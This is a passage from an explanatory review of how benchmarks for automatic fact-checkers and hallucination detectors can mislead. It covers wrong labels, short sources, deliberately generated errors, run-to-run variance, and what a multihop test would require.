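The benchmark's test labels are public, so any recent model may have seen them in training. Hobbs and Hinson say they can't rule this out for the models they used. Developers can also tune their design choices to the benchmark without training a model on it. GauntletScore scored 80.07 percent on the development claims that Hobbs and Hinson used to set its rules and 79.26 percent on a fresh batch. That drop of 0.81 points is small, but nearly as large as the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked systems.

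Most of the source documents are short. Two-thirds of the test claims come with fewer than 400 words of source, and only 12 percent with 800 or more. A checker that can't combine distant passages therefore loses little. To see what it would lose, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and again on chunks of 500 tokens. They measured how far chunking separates a claim's evidence with

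difference = overlap(claim, document) − highest overlap(claim, any one chunk)

where overlap is the share of the claim's word pairs that also appear in the text. When the difference was above zero, chunking turned more than 10 percent of verdicts from supported to unsupported on eight of eleven datasets. The opposite change stayed below 5 percent.

LLM-AggreFact's selection of claims makes small checkers look stronger than they do on some other datasets. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) added three other datasets to a sample from LLM-AggreFact and compared Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with OpenAI's o1, which was given nine worked examples. o1 led by only 3.4 points of macro-F1 on the LLM-AggreFact claims, but by 10.4 on HoVer's multihop claims and 15.8 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data. Training a model of similar size on 25,200 constructed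 multihop examples as well as ordinary entailment data raised its HoVer score from 75.6 to 81.0 but barely changed its LLM-AggreFact score.

Including examples in the prompt also raised o1's overall score from 85.4 to 88.7 and helped nearly all the general models in the study. A leaderboard that tests such models without examples may therefore understate what they can do.

### Wrong and doubtful labels

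When a label in a test set is wrong, a checker that gives the correct answer loses points. To find such labels, Seo and colleagues had four large models judge 1,749 claims. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 344 claims where a model disagreed with the label and three further model judges accepted its reasoning. They decided that the label was wrong in 117 cases, that the claim was ambiguous in 159, and that the model had made a mistake in 68.

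Those wrong and ambiguous labels make up 16 percent of the sample. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the full datasets, because they first removed unclear claims and balanced the labels. The labels on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries still look unreliable. The sample had 47 of these summaries labeled "unsupported" before the review and 21 after it, plus 12 of either original label that were judged ambiguous. A checker that agreed with the reviewers on every clear case could have caught at most 33 of the original 47, or 70 percent, so its balanced accuracy could not have exceeded 85 percent. Similar labeling problems may partly explain why leading systems have stayed below 70 on the full dataset.

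Labeling errors especially distort scores for rare classes. If annotators wrongly marked 1 percent of RAGTruth's supported claims as unsupported, about 150 of the 1,269 claims labeled unsupported would actually be supported, and a perfect checker would appear to catch only 88 percent of unsupported claims.

After the corrections, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth of nine systems, behind o1 and two open reasoning models. Part of this shift may come from the correction method, which looked for wrong labels only where large models disagreed with them. It misses wrong labels that the models agree with, so its corrections tend to favour models of that kind. The reviewers also read the models' arguments before deciding, and a persuasive argument for a wrong verdict could have swayed them.

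There is some evidence that reading arguments helps people more than it misleads them. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with doctorate-level training judged claims from long research reports written by AI agents. Some of the claims had known answers, which the specialists couldn't see. Working without help, they were right on only 60.8 percent of these. Automatic checkers were then allowed to dispute the labels by submitting evidence, and an expert ruled on each dispute. After three more rounds, accuracy on the known answers was 90.9 percent. Claims in research reports are harder to judge than most of those in LLM-AggreFact, but the result casts doubt on any benchmark that relies on one expert reading each claim once.

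Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how bad labels affect scores. They built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied documents. They gave their 18 annotators two rounds of training, but a single annotator was still right only about 77 percent of the time, and two who agreed were right 89 percent of the time. The team therefore collected up to six votes per sentence.

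They then spoiled 15 percent of the test labels on purpose. If a checker's true accuracy is a and a random share e of the labels is wrong, its measured accuracy should be

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

For their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *a* was 74.9 percent, so the formula gives 67.4 percent, and the measured score was 66.4. When the wrong labels instead came from annotators who had disagreed with the final verdict, the judge scored between 70.7 and 72.4. People tend to mislabel hard claims, which the judge often gets wrong too, so some of its errors match the wrong labels and count as correct.

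Labels from a language model distorted scores the most, by inflating them. Chen and colleagues tested a judge whose prompt included a few labelled examples. When they replaced the human labels with a model's verdicts, the judge's measured accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.0 percent, because the test now mostly measured whether two similar judges agreed.

### Harder conditions

Detectors did worse on TRIVIA+ when the supplied text was long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 for finding faulty answers was 0.71 on texts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on texts above 5,000 characters, which is only about 800 words. A model that Chen and colleagues trained for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50. F1 also depends on how common errors are, so a different share of faulty answers among the long texts could explain some of the drop.

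The origin of the errors affected scores more than length did. When trained on each dataset in turn, the same checker reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, whose errors came from a model told to hallucinate. It scored 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, whose errors arose without such instructions. Deliberate errors evidently leave traces that a trained checker can detect without comparing the answer with its source.

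HalluMix, a set of about 6,500 examples, has this weakness more obviously. Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) made many of its faulty summaries by pairing a sound summary with an unrelated document, so the whole subject is wrong rather than one dose or date. To imitate a noisy search, they also added ten irrelevant passages to each sound example but none to the faulty ones. A checker trained on this data could learn to accept an answer because it comes with irrelevant text. The researchers work for Quotient AI, whose own checker came first with 82.1 percent accuracy, 1.3 points ahead of the next two. The ranking also depended on the mix of tasks. Patronus Lynx, a trained checker, was third overall but fifth without the summaries.

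Most of these tests give the checker a text that contains the evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the evidence a model had to find itself. It used 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three annotators judged each claim against web pages from approved sites and recorded the passage that decided the label. The table gives macro-F1 over three labels (supported, refuted, not enough information) for 1,738 of the claims.

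| Model | Deciding passage only | Longer extract from the page | Extracts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |

The gap between the best and worst model grows from 0.08 when they are given only the deciding passage to 0.25 when they are given several pages. A benchmark with short documents is closer to the single-passage test, so it may make checkers look more alike than they would on a long report. The two commercial models lost almost no accuracy from having to choose among pages, but both lost some when the deciding passage was inside a longer text.

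Niwa and colleagues also marked which claims answered the question directly. All six models were less accurate on these than on the supplementary claims, by 4 to 12 points, though the gap was statistically significant for only three. Supplementary claims outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so an overall score mostly reflects the claims that matter less.

The test also varied whether models were given the claim alone or with the question and full answer. The commercial models' results changed little, but the four open models, all small, did far worse with the added context. Given the deciding passage, LLM-jp-4 labelled 54 percent of claims supported when they were presented alone and 93 percent when the full answer was included, as if the rest of the answer were evidence. This is a serious weakness because an editor would want a checker to use the surrounding text to work out who "he"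 is, and a benchmark of isolated sentences can't reveal it.

### Running the same check twice

A large model can give different verdicts on the same claim and source from one run to the next. Cochran (2026) measured this in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, which compared two systems that answered questions about 24 research papers. GPT-5.4 checked each cited claim against its cited passages and gave it one of four labels. A second run on identical inputs changed 19 of 132 verdicts (14%) for one system and 24 of 241 (10%) for the other. Some changes were probably between neighbouring labels such as "supported" and "partial", and many cancelled out, so the overall rates moved by at most four percentage points.

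Four points is still more than the gap between many checkers. On a dataset with 57 unsupported claims, changing 10 percent of the verdicts would affect about six of those claims. If all six verdicts changed in the same direction, the catch rate would move by more than 10 points and balanced accuracy by more than 5. A published score from a single run has this uncertainty in addition to sampling error.

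Repeating a check can't reveal an error that occurs every time. Cochran's script had cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters, which removed evidence for nearly all of the first system's claims and none of the second's. With the full passages, 57 of the 132 verdicts changed, and the share of the first system's claims counted as supported rose from 19 to 54 percent. The second system, which had been well ahead on this measure, fell behind.

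The fault became apparent only when two people labelled 100 of the claims. They agreed with each other on 94. The automatic checker agreed with the two people on 50 and 54 claims before the repair, and on 65 and 69 after it. In almost all the remaining disagreements, the people labelled the claim supported and the checker labelled it partial.

### What a test of multihop checking needs

No single widely used test shows how well checkers handle claims like the one about the maker of Tarvex. Each existing test set lacks at least one of the things this would require: claims with a known number of hops and marked evidence, sources long enough for the pieces of evidence to be far apart, errors that models made without being told to, and labels that several people have reviewed.

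| Test | Known hops | Long sources | Unprompted errors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | No | Few | Mostly | People, with some errors |
| TRIVIA+ | No | Some | Yes | People, up to six votes |
| HoVer | Yes | No | No | People |
| MontageLie | No | Yes | No | Set by construction |

Unless the hops are known, a low score could come from hard wording or poor labels as easily as from a failure to connect the hops. Marked evidence also lets researchers run the deletion test with a control. The test needs plenty of supported multihop claims too, because a pairwise checker that rejects every multihop claim would score very well if all of them were unsupported. Godbole and Jia's overlap measure is a quick way to find candidates, since it picks out claims whose wording comes from more than one part of a document.

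The main obstacle is the number of claims people would have to label. Measuring a catch rate of about 80 percent to within 5 points takes roughly 250 unsupported claims for each number of hops. If errors are as rare as in RAGTruth, about one claim in 13, people would have to label more than 3,200 claims to find that many. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, and at that price labeling enough claims of two, three and four hops would cost around $73,000 in total. FactCG reports that only 3 to 7 percent of the claims models write have four hops, so a program would first have to sort through 50,000 to 100,000 claims to find enough of them.

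Having people review only the claims that several checkers disagree on would take far less work, but the resulting test would leave out every error that all the checkers miss.
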